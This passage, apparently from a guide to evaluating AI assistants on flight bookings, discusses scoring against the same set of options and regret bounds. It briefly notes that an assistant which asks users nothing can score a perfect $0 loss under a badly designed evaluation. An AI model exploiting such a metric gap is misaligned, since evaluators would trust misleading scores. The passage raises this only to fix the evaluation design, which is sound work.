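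A fair comparison also requires scoring both assistants against the same alternatives. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026), a paper on learning people's priorities for allocating donor hearts, points out that a limit on regret for one set of options generally doesn't hold for another. After the user has ruled out overnight stops, B's maximum regret is $35 among the three flights. If the saved list also contained a direct flight at $320 leaving at 8:30, B's maximum regret would be $100. An evaluator who scored X against three flights and Y against four could therefore favour X just because its list was shorter. The paper's remedy is to estimate the preferences themselves closely, because a good estimate carries over to new options. That takes more questions, so for a single comparison it is usually easier to keep the list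 of flights the same.

The limits on users' preferences should also come from the evaluator's questions, not the assistant's. Otherwise, an assistant that asks nothing leaves every range wide, so its lowest possible loss is $0, while one that asks good questions produces evidence that can count against its own bookings. If users' reasons reveal a new feature halfway through the study, such as legroom, the evaluator should add it to the list and recalculate everyone's losses, as with a versioned rubric.
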